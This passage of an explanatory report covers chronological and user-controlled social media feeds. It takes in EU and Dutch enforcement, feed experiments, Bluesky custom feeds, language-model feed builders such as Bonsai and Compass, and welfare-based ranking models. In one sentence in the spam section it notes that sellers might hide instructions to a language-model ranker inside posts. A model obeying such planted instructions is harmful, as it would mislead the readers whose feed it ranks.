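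Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The orders are provisional, and Meta told the appeal court that it would contest the alleged breach in separate proceedings. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported in August that Meta seemed to comply with every order. Checking had taken months because Meta released the changes in stages and showed different versions to different users. The group still disputed whether Meta had met the deadlines.

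### Enforcement by the European Commission

The Dutch orders protect only users in the Netherlands. According to Fabbri, the Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, had issued no official interpretation of Article 27(3) by the end of July 2026. Its first fine under the DSA was €120 million for X. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the violations as deceptive blue checkmarks, an inaccessible archive of adverts and restrictions on researchers' access to data, none of which concerned the choice of feed.

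The Commission has instead challenged the profiled feeds themselves, under platforms' duty to assess and reduce risks to users. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the law (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026)). It reached a similar preliminary view on Facebook and Instagram in July. Meta disputes that view and could face a fine of more than $12 billion (Duffy's *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds* (2026)), roughly a thousand times the maximum penalty in the Dutch case.

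On 6 November 2026, the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something, so pressing "not interested" may not change the feed enough (Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*). It suggested that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences and stop using viewing time to recommend videos. TikTok called several of the Commission's statements fundamentally inaccurate, according to mitk.am's Armenian-language report *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026).

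TikTok could make both changes and still profile its users. Because the changes would alter what the profile contains, they would affect even users who never open the settings. But removing viewing time would give likes, shares and comments more influence, and people also comment on posts they strongly dislike. The result would depend on how much of the weight taken from viewing time went to explicit preferences.

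### How many people switch

Few people choose a feed that does not profile them when they have the option. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* cites research on Twitter in 2022 which found that between 1 and 10 per cent of users opted out of the algorithmic feed. On TikTok, only 0.2 per cent choose the non-personalised feed, according to a Commission official quoted by mitk.am.

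Users who keep a profiled feed do not necessarily endorse being profiled, because such choices can depend heavily on the default. According to a 2021 Meta document, which Massachusetts quoted in a lawsuit against the company, 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35 per cent left them hidden when Meta hid them by default.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, somewhat under 1 per cent of people would hide the counts when they were shown by default, 65 per cent would restore them when they were hidden by default, and the remaining 34 per cent or so would accept either setting. The opt-in figure therefore badly understates how many people would accept not seeing like counts, although most people did want them.

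The equivalent test for feeds would give a random group of new users the non-profiled feed by default and count how many keep it. That share would probably overestimate real demand, just as the opt-in share underestimates it, so real demand should lie between the two. Asking everyone to choose when they first open the app would avoid setting a default, but new users would be guessing, so the app should ask again after they have tried both feeds for a week.

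Platforms can also increase the use of ranking controls without changing the default. Participants in the industry workshop said that most of these controls, other than following, reach only a few per cent of users. They had tried introducing the controls to new users, prompting people at certain points in a session and placing controls on each post. One platform showed that such measures could increase participation up to tenfold, which would still raise a rate of 0.2 per cent to only 2 per cent.

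The Dutch case has created a natural experiment. Since January 2026, Dutch users have had a setting that lasts, while users elsewhere in the EU still have the old version that resets. If use of the chronological feed rose in the Netherlands but not in Belgium, the resets probably caused much of the earlier low uptake. Meta has the data to check this. Fabbri notes that the Commission invited bids in August 2025 for research on how often people use such controls, and still considers it an open question whether users will use the control they have gained.

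### Experiments with chronological feeds

Companies have also assigned chronological feeds to random groups of users, and the workshop paper brings together the public results.

| Test | Use | Low-quality content, as a share of posts seen |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Time down 3% after 10 days and still falling | |
| Facebook, 2020 | Time down 20% over three months | "Untrustworthy" up 70% |
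| Instagram, 2020 | Time down 10% over three months | "Untrustworthy" up 20% |
| Twitter, group started in 2016 | About 38% fewer posts seen per day | "Marginally abusive" up about 8% |

The 2020 results come from *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023), a study done with Meta during the American presidential election.

The proportion of bad content rose, but people also saw fewer posts. If the number of posts seen on Facebook fell in proportion to time spent, users saw about 36 per cent more untrustworthy posts in total (1.7 × 0.8 = 1.36). On Twitter, the same calculation gives about a third fewer marginally abusive posts (1.08 × 0.62 = 0.67). Whether the chronological feed exposed people to more harm can therefore depend on whether the proportion or the total matters.

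The ordinary feeds combined engagement predictions with measures of quality, and a simple chronological order uses neither, so these results also don't show that engagement ranking favours trustworthy sources. The test feeds weren't purely chronological, since such experiments typically keep some quality filters and rules for variety.

Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political polarisation over the three months. According to the workshop paper, large ranking changes typically shift broad attitudes like this by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A shift of 0.05 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

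A later experiment suggests that turning off the algorithm may not reveal its influence on people who have already used it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) reports a study that assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more and shifted towards conservative positions on some issues, including the war in Ukraine. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off.

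A chronological feed can preserve the algorithm's earlier influence, because a recommender may have suggested many of the followed accounts that the feed uses as a record of deliberate choices.

### Why less use is hard to interpret

People could spend less time on a chronological feed because it is worse, because it is less tempting, or because they reach the end. Consumentenbond points out that Meta's chronological timeline ends because strangers' posts no longer fill it indefinitely. Some of the drop in time spent may therefore come from people running out of posts to scroll through.

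Suppose someone's use falls from 60 minutes to 48, and they spend the other 12 asleep. Their friends' best news is now harder to find, which makes each remaining minute worth 0.2 units less, a total loss of 9.6. If a minute of sleep is worth 1 unit more than a minute of scrolling, they gain 12 and are better off by 2.4. If it is worth only 0.5 more, they gain 6 and are worse off by 3.6. The company would record the same 20 per cent fall in use in both cases. If the person instead spends those 12 minutes on another app's profiled feed, they may gain nothing from them.

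Users' opinions of the posts themselves are mixed too. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that Twitter users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political tweets. They also said the algorithm's tweets left them feeling happier, angrier, sadder and more anxious than the chronological ones did. A calmer feed could suit people who want to use their phones less but disappoint those who want entertainment.

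Most of these experiments assigned a chronological feed to people who hadn't asked for it, so the average result could be poor even if the feed greatly helps the small group that would choose it. To test this, a platform could offer the feed to its users, give it immediately to a random half of those who accept, and compare the two halves after a month. It should then ask both halves which feed they want to keep.

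### Frequent posters

A chronological feed ranks posts by time, so it doesn't learn from impulsive clicks, but it doesn't learn anything about reflective interest either. Someone may follow a cousin for news of her children and have no interest in her football commentary, and the feed won't distinguish between the two. In the algorithm's defence, the Twitter study notes that people with finer control might deliberately choose some of the same posts the algorithm picks from the accounts they follow.

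Sorting by time also rewards people for posting often. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts, of which 95 post once a day and five post 40 times. The five produce 200 of the day's 295 posts. If the person reads the latest 50 and posts arrive evenly through the day, about 34 will come from those five accounts, and each of the other 95 accounts has a 17 per cent chance of appearing. If the five accounts double their output, that chance falls to about 10 per cent.

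Flooding a chronological feed is easy, because an account can schedule posts, split one announcement into six, or delete an old post and publish it again. It can also post just before its followers usually open the app. An engagement-based system ranks a dull post low if it predicts that people will ignore it, but a chronological feed puts every new post at the top. Followers can unfollow the worst offenders, but then they also lose the posts they wanted.

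The experiments probably understate the problem because they changed only a minority of feeds, which gave creators little reason to post more. If a chronological feed became the default for everyone, posting more often would become one of the easiest ways to reach people.

Limiting how many posts each account can place in the feed would help. With a limit of two a day, the 100 accounts would supply 105 posts, and each friend's post would have a 48 per cent chance of being among the 50 that the person reads. The limit is the same for every reader, so it needs no profile and should be compatible with Article 38. But it would also hide most of an account's live commentary, even from someone who followed the account to read it. Readers could exempt that account if the platform or a third-party feed let them write the rule themselves.

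## Can users compose their own ranking rules?

A reader who wants to limit how often each account appears, except for a favourite, has to write that rule or find one that somebody else has written.

Middleware is third-party software that ranks or filters a platform's content on the user's behalf. Francis Fukuyama and five co-authors proposed it in 2020 to reduce dominant platforms' power over public debate. The platform would still host the posts, but users would choose among competing services to rank them. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes some services that writers on the subject have imagined, such as a civil rights organisation's feed or a fact-checking layer from a trusted news source.

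Middleware could also help people act on their reflective interest. They could choose a ranking service in advance, as with a chronological feed, and the service might have less reason than an advertising company to keep them scrolling. The same literature raises doubts about who would pay for the servers, about giving ranking services access to users' data, and about whether a small service could recommend as well as a company that records every click.

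These doubts remained mostly theoretical until 2023, when Bluesky, a microblogging service similar to X, began to let anyone publish a custom feed.

### How a custom feed works

A custom feed is a program that runs on a server, which need not belong to Bluesky. Its creator can run that server or use a feed-building service such as SkyFeed or Graze. Bluesky is built on the AT Protocol, an open standard for exchanging posts and accounts between servers. The developers' guide, AT Protocol's *Custom Feeds*, sets out what happens:

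1. The creator publishes a record in their own account that declares the feed and names the service running it.
2. When a reader opens the feed, Bluesky's server looks up the record and sends the service a request. The reader's own key signs the request, so the service can tell who is asking.
3. The service returns an ordered list of post addresses, without any text or pictures.
4. Bluesky's server fetches the posts, adds details such as authors' names and like counts, and sends the finished feed to the reader's app.

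The service can choose the addresses however it likes. The guide recommends that most services subscribe to a live stream of everything published on the network and keep the posts they need. A gardening feed, for example, might include posts with the word "allotment", leave out those with more than five hashtags, and put the newest first. All its readers would get the same list, but a service can also personalise the list because it can identify who is requesting it. One creator interviewed by Zhou and colleagues built a feed that draws on the accounts each reader follows.

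### Many feeds, few readers

In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues collected data on 88,302 custom feeds from 41,955 creators, about one in 800 of the 33.2 million accounts they had searched. Two years earlier, the study *Bluesky* (2024) had put the total at 39,639 feeds from 18,352 creators.

The protocol doesn't reveal who reads or pins a feed, so the researchers used likes as a substitute. About 44 per cent of the feeds had no likes, and the rest had a median of three.

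| Likes | Share of feeds with at least one like |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 77.0% |
| 11 to 100 | 20.2% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 2.5% |
| More than 1,000 | 0.2% (121 feeds) |

The most popular feed had 50,757 likes, nearly 4 per cent of the total. These figures understate use, since many people must read feeds without liking them. A feed can also suit its only reader perfectly, and many of the 24 creators interviewed had started by building one for themselves. But middleware can do little to limit a platform's influence if most people never find an alternative. One creator complained that Bluesky's feed directory still showed new users the same top feeds as two years before. Another had sent thousands of messages to tell people that custom feeds existed.

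Most of the rules are crude. Of the 24 creators, 21 used a feed-building service, and nearly all relied on keywords. Some admitted they didn't fully understand the search expressions they had written, and one avoided changing the settings for that reason. A few toolmakers therefore determine what most creators can do. In 2024, three services hosted 95.8 per cent of all custom feeds, and SkyFeed alone about 86 per cent, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024).

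While Zhou and colleagues were finishing their paper, For You became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky. Users could choose freely among other people's rules, and more of them liked For You, which predicts what each user wants, than any keyword feed. This suggests that many users want something that rules written for everybody don't provide. It doesn't show that they prefer to follow their impulses, because they may have wanted to discover posts that no keyword would have found.

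### Describing a feed in ordinary language

Language models let people describe a feed without writing search expressions. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) builds Bluesky feeds from a user's written intention. If a user asks for thoughtful posts about climate policy and no party politics, a language model suggests accounts, existing feeds and search terms to draw on, along with a list of things to include or limit. The user can edit all of it. The system then collects posts from the past four days, up to 100 from each source, and looks for new ones every half hour.

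The model then scores each post from 0 to 10 against the criteria. A post that the user would strongly prefer gets 8 to 10, one that the criteria don't cover gets 3 or 4, and one that the user never wants to see gets 0 and disappears. Finally, the system ranks the remaining posts by a mixture of relevance, recency and popularity. The user sets this mixture by choosing a preset such as "Focused" or "Trending".

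It combines the three with a weighted Borda count, a voting method that gives each post points for its position on each list. With three posts, first place on a list earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. The posts and weights here are invented:

| Post | Relevance | Age | Popularity | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with an economist | 9 | 20 hours | 15 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
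| Chart of heat-pump sales | 7 | 6 hours | 90 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Row about a climate march | 5 | 1 hour | 800 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The interview ranks first when relevance has most of the weight, but shifting that weight to recency and popularity puts the quarrel on top. Bonsai calculates popularity as likes + 3 × reposts + 2 × replies. Users who favour popularity therefore bring other people's engagement, including angry replies, back into their feeds.

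Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Seven people then checked posts from 14 of these feeds against the users' written criteria. They rated 70 per cent of the posts as relevant or better and 16 per cent as not relevant, and judged that another 7 per cent should have been excluded. This shows that the feeds mostly matched users' instructions, but the trial had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people were more satisfied than they would have been with another feed.

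Participants did describe benefits that a relevance score wouldn't measure. One enjoyed being able to like and reply to posts without worrying that this would change what they saw next. Another said they felt obliged to follow certain academics, whether or not they wanted to read them. Written criteria let people separate these social gestures from requests for content, a distinction that a system that learns from engagement can't easily make.

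### What people can't or won't write down

Some preferences are hard to put into words. One participant struggled to describe their sense of humour. Another compared the task to that of the American judge who could not define pornography but knew it when he saw it. Several wanted to give the system examples of posts they liked or disliked, which would bring back some of the behavioural data that written criteria were meant to replace.

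Other preferences are easy to describe but uncomfortable to admit. One participant wanted fewer posts about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when other people had to live through the conflict. Another felt bad about writing rules that would create an echo chamber, though they acknowledged that their ordinary feed was one too. People who feel this way may write a more high-minded request than they would endorse in private.

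One participant was less restrained, asking for trustworthy, neutral sources but allowing "a bit of liberal bias" and excluding conservative outlets. The Twitter users were similarly selective, since their stated preferences produced a timeline with fewer of their opponents' posts. Feeds that people write for themselves could well be more partisan than the ones they replace.

Writing also takes effort, and people differ in how much they will put in. Four participants kept refining their feeds and found it worthwhile. Five made a few changes and stopped once their feeds were good enough. The other six were disappointed by their first feed and either gave up or built a different one. Most people would probably put in less effort than these 15, who had volunteered for the study and who, with one exception, were academics and so write for a living.

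A control can be useful to the people who choose it even if few do. Industry participants in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* said that when people use ranking controls, the results correlate well with survey answers and measures of quality. They were referring to simpler controls, such as following an account or asking to see less of something, so this supports written rules only indirectly.

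### Asking while people scroll

A written request can also go out of date without anyone noticing. If the platform keeps learning from clicks, the feed will drift towards whatever the person clicks, and the person has to remember to correct it. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tried to solve both problems with a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that asks for small corrections during ordinary browsing.

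A user names a topic and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". A language model expands the topic into a short list of the kinds of video it covers. YouTube loads videos before the viewer reaches them, which gives Compass time to describe each one from its title, other details and three still images. Compass then converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compares it with the embedding of each preference.

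If a match is uncertain, Compass asks the user whether the video fits and revises its list based on the answer. It also suggests new preferences. For example, if someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, it might suggest avoiding games.

Compass can't change YouTube's ranking score directly, so it simulates engagement to influence it. When fewer than 6 per cent of the videos from the past 48 hours match a "See More" preference, Compass searches for matching videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. If YouTube's recommendations are slow to adjust, Compass inserts matching videos directly into the feed. It removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference.

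The researchers tested Compass over ten days with 15 people, who each completed up to five half-hour sessions. Eight used the full system. The other seven used a version that had the same kind of written preferences and the same filter for unwanted videos but didn't prompt them while they scrolled. That version steered YouTube once for each new preference, and after that only when the user pressed a button.

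| | Full Compass | Comparison version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Videos matching a "See More" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

The seven people in the comparison group made one change in total. One of them forgot the system was there, calling it "out of sight, out of mind". The Compass group made 92 changes, 73 of them in the feed. This is good evidence that people rarely go back to a settings page, even when they are paid to take part in a study, and that they will make corrections if asked.

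The share of matching videos is less informative than the viewing times, because Compass put those videos in the feed. Barua and colleagues also found that the comparison group's feeds were catching up, gaining about six percentage points more per session, although they were still behind at the end. People in the Compass group spent 58.7 per cent of their viewing time on the 49.3 per cent of videos that matched. On average they watched a matching video for roughly one and a half times as long as any other, so they weren't just tolerating videos they had asked for but didn't enjoy.

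It is harder to tell whether those requests expressed reflective interest. People mostly reacted to what was on the screen and asked for topics such as the Beatles or the sitcom *Malcolm in the Middle*. Few mentioned pacing or compulsive use. Compass also bases some of its suggestions on what a person has been watching, so it could turn an evening of impulsive viewing into a written preference that the user accepts with one tap. The Compass group gave higher ratings for purposeful scrolling and time well spent, but with so few people, both differences could be due to chance. Only their greater sense of control over the feed was statistically significant.

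The two groups did not clearly differ in how much unwanted content they saw, which isn't surprising because both versions filtered it out. The researchers recruited participants through personal connections and assigned them alternately to the two versions. They describe their results as suggestive.

### What companies have built

In March 2026, Bluesky announced its own tool, Attie, a separate app that uses Anthropic's Claude models to build a feed from a typed request, such as one for electronic music from people in the user's network. The app may already be able to infer the user's interests from public data in their Bluesky account, according to The Indian Express' *Bluesky introduces Attie, a new app* (2026). That saves typing, but past behaviour can then shape a feed that is supposed to follow a stated wish.

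Attie was still in closed testing in September. MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app* reported in the spring that existing Bluesky users had shown little enthusiasm for it. MySky, another feed on the network, puts its whole ranking process in a settings panel, where readers can see each step as it runs (AT Protocol's *MySky* introduced it on 24 September).

Larger platforms have adopted parts of the idea too. Instagram has topic controls, Threads takes written requests, and YouTube has tried a custom feed. But unlike with middleware, the company still runs the ranking. A request for more astronomy becomes one more input to a score whose other weights the user can't see, so they can't easily tell whether the system ignored the request or gave it little weight.

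El Malki and colleagues explain that cost, delay and safety problems have kept recommenders based on language models out of wide use. The cost depends heavily on the design. With 20 sources, Bonsai might have to score 2,000 posts to set up one feed. A thousand users with different criteria would need up to two million scores, even if they drew on the same posts. Compass's method could be much cheaper at that scale, because a service could describe each video once and then compare that description with each user's preferences, which takes very little computing.

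In a test on 408 pairs of videos and preferences, Compass's expanded lists were worse at identifying relevant videos than the topic name alone. The researchers kept the lists because people can read and edit them. Showing people a system's criteria may therefore make its recommendations slightly worse.

### Friends' data and server bills

Posts on Bluesky are public, so a feed service can read them without asking permission. On a platform where people post only to friends, a ranking service would need access to posts by people who never agreed to share them with it. If someone's 300 friends each picked a different service, that person's holiday photographs could go to 300 companies. Running the ranking on the reader's device would avoid this, but the language models in Bonsai and Compass run on outside servers.

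Custom feeds do risk exposing people's reading habits, which are more private than their posts. From each signed request, the operator learns that a particular person has opened the feed. Bluesky's own Discover feed uses more detailed records, such as clicks and views, and Bluesky has started to share this kind of data with feed operators. One operator told Zhou and colleagues that the data finally allowed "real recommendation work". A developer of a feed-building tool would rather nobody collected it, and worried that it would one day be used for personalised adverts.

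Both have a point. Feed operators need behavioural data to compete with a platform's recommendations, but if they rank by clicks, they will confuse impulsive with reflective interest just as the platform does. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Bluesky could release anonymous totals, such as how many people clicked or scrolled past each post in a feed. This would protect individual readers, though an operator could still use the totals to favour clickbait.

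Hobbyists currently do most of the work of building and running custom feeds, and often pay for it themselves. The developer of one tool, which hosts thousands of feeds, had about 150 sponsors and once received a $1,000 grant from Bluesky, but donations no longer cover his server costs. The operator of one of Bluesky's largest news feeds allows adverts in about 2 per cent of posts. He made between $2,000 and $3,000 in a year and gave roughly half of it to development projects. On its sales page, *Bluesky Custom Feeds*, Graze invites people to "turn your expertise into income" by running feeds with adverts.

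Advertising income generally grows with the number of posts people scroll past, so a feed operator who depends on it has the same reason as a large platform to keep readers scrolling. However, readers can switch feeds without losing their accounts or followers. Bluesky is reportedly considering subscriptions for Attie, which would weaken that incentive but would probably limit the tool to a small group of enthusiasts.

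### Spam that fits the rule, and feeds that change hands

Keyword feeds are easy to game because anyone can include the keyword. Feed creators told Zhou and colleagues about accounts that add the ten most popular hashtags to every post to sell things through Amazon links. One creator removes posts that combine popular hashtags with typical spam words. Others accept posts only from a list of approved accounts, which is much harder to game but also excludes newcomers whose posts are worth reading.

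A language model that reads the whole post should notice that a link to a blender has nothing to do with allotments. But a seller can write to suit the model, for instance by opening an advert for vitamins with a sober paragraph about evidence, and might also hide instructions to the model in the text. Neither Bonsai nor Compass faced anyone with a reason to try this. Private criteria give some protection because spammers can't see what each user wrote, but many users will ask for similar things that are easy to guess, such as "thoughtful" or "no politics".

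Readers also depend on the honesty of whoever runs the feed. One creator turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another pointed out that he could sell a popular feed without its readers knowing, and the buyer could then use it to push an agenda. Readers would soon notice a complete change of subject, but they would be much less likely to notice if a news feed left out one in ten articles critical of an advertiser.

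If operators had to publish their rules, readers could check them, but spammers could also use them to find the right keywords. Zhou and colleagues suggest showing readers a sample of the posts a feed includes and those it suppresses. That would expose a crude change without revealing the exact rule, but the news feed's operator could choose a sample that leaves out the missing articles. An independent auditor with confidential access to the rule could run it on the same public posts and compare the results with what readers received. Somebody would have to pay for the audit as well, and few feeds earn enough to cover it.

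## What would an objective built on user welfare maximise?

Most of the methods so far add a signal to the ranking score or let users adjust the score. A platform could also start from the goal of leaving users better off by their own standards, and treat clicks, replies and ratings as evidence of how well it is meeting that goal. But nobody can directly observe how much a video benefits someone, so any such objective needs a theory of how that benefit affects users' behaviour.

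### Value as a hidden variable

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, borrowed a method that social scientists use to measure things they can't observe, such as quality of life. They assumed that a user either values a recommended item or doesn't, and that this hidden fact influences what the user does with it. The objective is the probability that the user values the item, given everything they did.

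Calculating that probability requires one action whose meaning is known in advance, called the anchor. Milli and colleagues chose Twitter's "see less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on something they value. The model infers what other actions mean from how often they occur together with a press of the button.

Suppose people press the button for fewer such notifications on 2 per cent of the notifications they don't value, and on none of the others. If they press it on 1.4 per cent of the notifications they click, the model would estimate that 1.4 ÷ 2 = 70 per cent of the clicked notifications had no value. However, people often click to find out what a notification is about, and only then decide they want fewer like it. If clicking raises the pressing rate for unvalued notifications to 4 per cent, the same 1.4 per cent implies that only 35 per cent of the clicked notifications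 had no value. The model therefore has to allow for a link between clicking and pressing.

The researchers fitted the model to three days of data on Twitter notifications that recommended tweets, with and without this link.

| What the user did | Probability of value, without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Marked the tweet as a favourite | 0.67 | 0.95 |
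| Retweeted it | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Lingered for more than 20 seconds | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The version with the link is more plausible, since without it most actions appeared to lower the probability of value below the model's starting 50 per cent. But the researchers added the link because the earlier results seemed implausible, and plausibility was also their main test of the model. They recommend comparing the inferred values with survey answers, but report no such comparison. Until someone does that, it is hard to know how to interpret lingering, which goes from weak evidence against value to near-proof of it when one assumption changes.

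### How the anchor can fail

The method assumes that people press the button at different rates on items they value and items they don't, whatever else they did. It also assumes that pressing the button doesn't affect the other recorded actions, and that a press is equally strong evidence of low value whether or not the person clicked first.

Even the basic claim that nobody presses the button on something they value is doubtful. People press it to get fewer notifications, and they may want fewer about a friend whose tweets they value but don't need every day. Milli and colleagues rejected the favourite button as a positive anchor for a similar reason, because people also used it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

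For impulsive interest, the bigger problem is people who don't press the button when they should. Someone absorbed in a quarrel they would rather have avoided is unlikely to stop and ask to see fewer. The model assumes that, once a person has clicked on something worthless, lingering on it doesn't change how likely they are to press the button. If absorbed people press it less, the model overestimates the value of what they were looking at. This could also help explain why replies score 0.93 here, although they were the action that matched people's values least in Epstein and colleagues' study.

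The researchers also had to estimate how often people click on notifications they value. They compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others. If people clicked 2 per cent of the random notifications and 5 per cent of the algorithm's, the estimated click rate for valued notifications would be 8 per cent. The estimate would be the same if the algorithm had only found better clickbait. The researchers acknowledge that this is a risk when an algorithm has been trained on clicks.

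### Sessions that last too long

Milli and colleagues' objective also ignores what people would otherwise do with their time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan include this in the model behind *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, which Agarwal and colleagues later adapted to study return visits. The original model describes a single session:

expected benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

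Here v is the average value of an item while the person still wants more, and W is the value of the outside option (what they would do instead). After each item, q is the chance that they still want more, and p is the chance that the item is "moreish", so that they go on to the next one without thinking. The first term is the benefit from the items they wanted. The second is the loss from the items they watch after they have had enough but before they manage to stop.

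Let v be 3, W be 1 and q be 0.8, so that the person wants five items on average.

| Moreishness (p) | Items consumed | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0, because the person stays away |

If a platform made its content steadily more moreish, sessions would grow from five items to almost fifteen, and then the user would quit. The paper proves that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. This happens even if the platform wants to make users happy but mistakes session length for happiness.

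Longer sessions can also mean that users benefit more. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.9, the session grows from five items to ten and the benefit doubles to 20. A few surveys might help the platform tell whether sessions are growing for this reason or because of growing moreishness. If people report less satisfaction after longer sessions, the content is probably moreish, and the platform should rely less on viewing time. The platform could also suggest a break and see how many people leave at once. If many do, they had probably already had enough.

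### Enrichment and temptation

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) draws on this model to study which item a person chooses rather than how long they stay. Its own model suits services like YouTube and Netflix better than social feeds, where people have usually seen a post before they can decide whether to look at it.

In the model, each item has two scores for each user. Enrichment is the value the user gets from consuming the item, and temptation is the pull it exerts at the moment of choice. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it:

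choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

feedback score = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation

The weights c and f can differ between people, but Anwar and colleagues assume that f is always larger than c. People usually stop to think when they rate something, so a rating should depend more on enrichment than a choice does.

Suppose someone's choices give enrichment a weight of 0.3 and their ratings give it 0.7.

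| Item | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Feedback score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Drama | 5 | 6 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Gossip clip | 1 | 9 | 6.6 | 3.4 |

The ratings rank the items in the opposite order from the choices, the pattern Todd Yellin described at Netflix. In this model, both kinds of data are partly right about the person, but the service can't determine what to recommend from either.

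### What the person would do instead

The person always takes the available option with the highest choice score, whether it is on the service or outside it. The outside alternative is either another app (enrichment 1, temptation 7, choice score 5.2) or studying (enrichment 9, temptation 3, choice score 4.8). The table shows how much enrichment the person ends up with.

| Recommended item | If the alternative is another app | If the alternative is studying |
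|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 1 (uses the other app) | 9 (studies) |
| Drama | 5 (watches the drama) | 5 (watches the drama) |
| Gossip clip | 1 (watches the clip) | 1 (watches the clip) |
| Nothing | 1 (uses the other app) | 9 (studies) |

If the person would otherwise use another app, only showing them the drama does any good. If they would otherwise study, showing the documentary is as good as showing nothing, because they ignore it and study. A service that ranked by enrichment alone would do nothing for them, because they never watch the most enriching item in the catalogue.

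The paper describes one author's experience of this with Netflix's old postal service. Their first DVD was *Lawrence of Arabia*, a biography almost four hours long, which they returned unwatched four months later and eventually saw on a 15-hour flight. The documentary, with a choice score of 3.8, would also be chosen on a flight if the only alternative scored 2.

Anwar and colleagues therefore propose maximising consumed enrichment, the enrichment of whatever people end up doing, on the service or elsewhere. A person's alternative is usually unknown, so the service has to work with probabilities. If the person would study with probability s, recommending the documentary yields 9s + 1 × (1 − s) = 1 + 8s on average, while the drama always yields 5. The service should therefore recommend the documentary when s is above 0.5.

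Most models of demand have no such rule because they infer how much people value something from what they choose. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), for example, models Netflix users as choosing one title or nothing each day, with the average value of choosing nothing fixed as the baseline. This is sensible for predicting viewing, but if a student watches the drama instead of studying, the model treats the drama as worth more to them that day. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) instead defines a user's regret as the loss when the chosen option turns out worse than one they passed up. By that measure, the student's regret is 9 − 5 = 4.

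### Why the greedy rule works

The rule in the example is what computer scientists call greedy, because it takes the best immediate result without planning ahead. Anwar and colleagues prove that applying it every time also maximises total enrichment over many rounds, provided the service's only unknown is which alternative the person has at that moment.

Showing the best item first works because, in this model, the service gains nothing by waiting. The person's tastes don't change, and a choice in one round doesn't affect the alternatives in the next. If they ignore an item, it is still available in the next round. A plan that saves the best item for later can therefore show it earlier without lowering the expected total.

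One item often prepares someone for another. The gradual playlists in Nonnemaker and colleagues' experiment relied on this, but the greedy rule would never play a song just because it prepared the listener for a later one. The rule would also work poorly for teaching algebra, since the first lesson may be dull and useful only as preparation for the tenth.

In the model, an extra recommendation can also do harm. If the service shows the documentary and the drama together, the student watches the drama and ends up 4 units worse off than if they had studied. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* reaches a related conclusion about screens with many options. If each thumbnail has an independent 10 per cent chance of triggering an impulsive choice, a screen of ten has a 65 per cent chance of triggering at least one. More options also make it more likely that something good is among them,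 so the best number depends on how moreish the content is.

### Estimating enrichment from choices and ratings

If the service knows both weights and both scores, it can work out an item's enrichment and temptation. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the drama's two scores add up to enrichment plus temptation, which is 11. The feedback score minus the choice score is −0.4, which equals 0.4 × (enrichment − temptation). Enrichment is therefore 1 lower than temptation, so enrichment is 5 and temptation is 6.

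In practice, the service has to estimate the scores and the weights together from records of what it showed people, what they chose and how they rated it. Anwar and colleagues' method describes each user and item with a short list of numbers and adjusts the lists until the predicted choices and ratings fit the records. The service must know when someone chose an outside option, but not which one. It assumes that the options' choice scores follow a normal distribution, and asks people in short surveys how enriching their alternatives are on average. It can then calculate:

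expected enrichment = P × (item's enrichment) + (1 − P) × (average enrichment of the alternatives)

where P is the probability that the person chooses the item.

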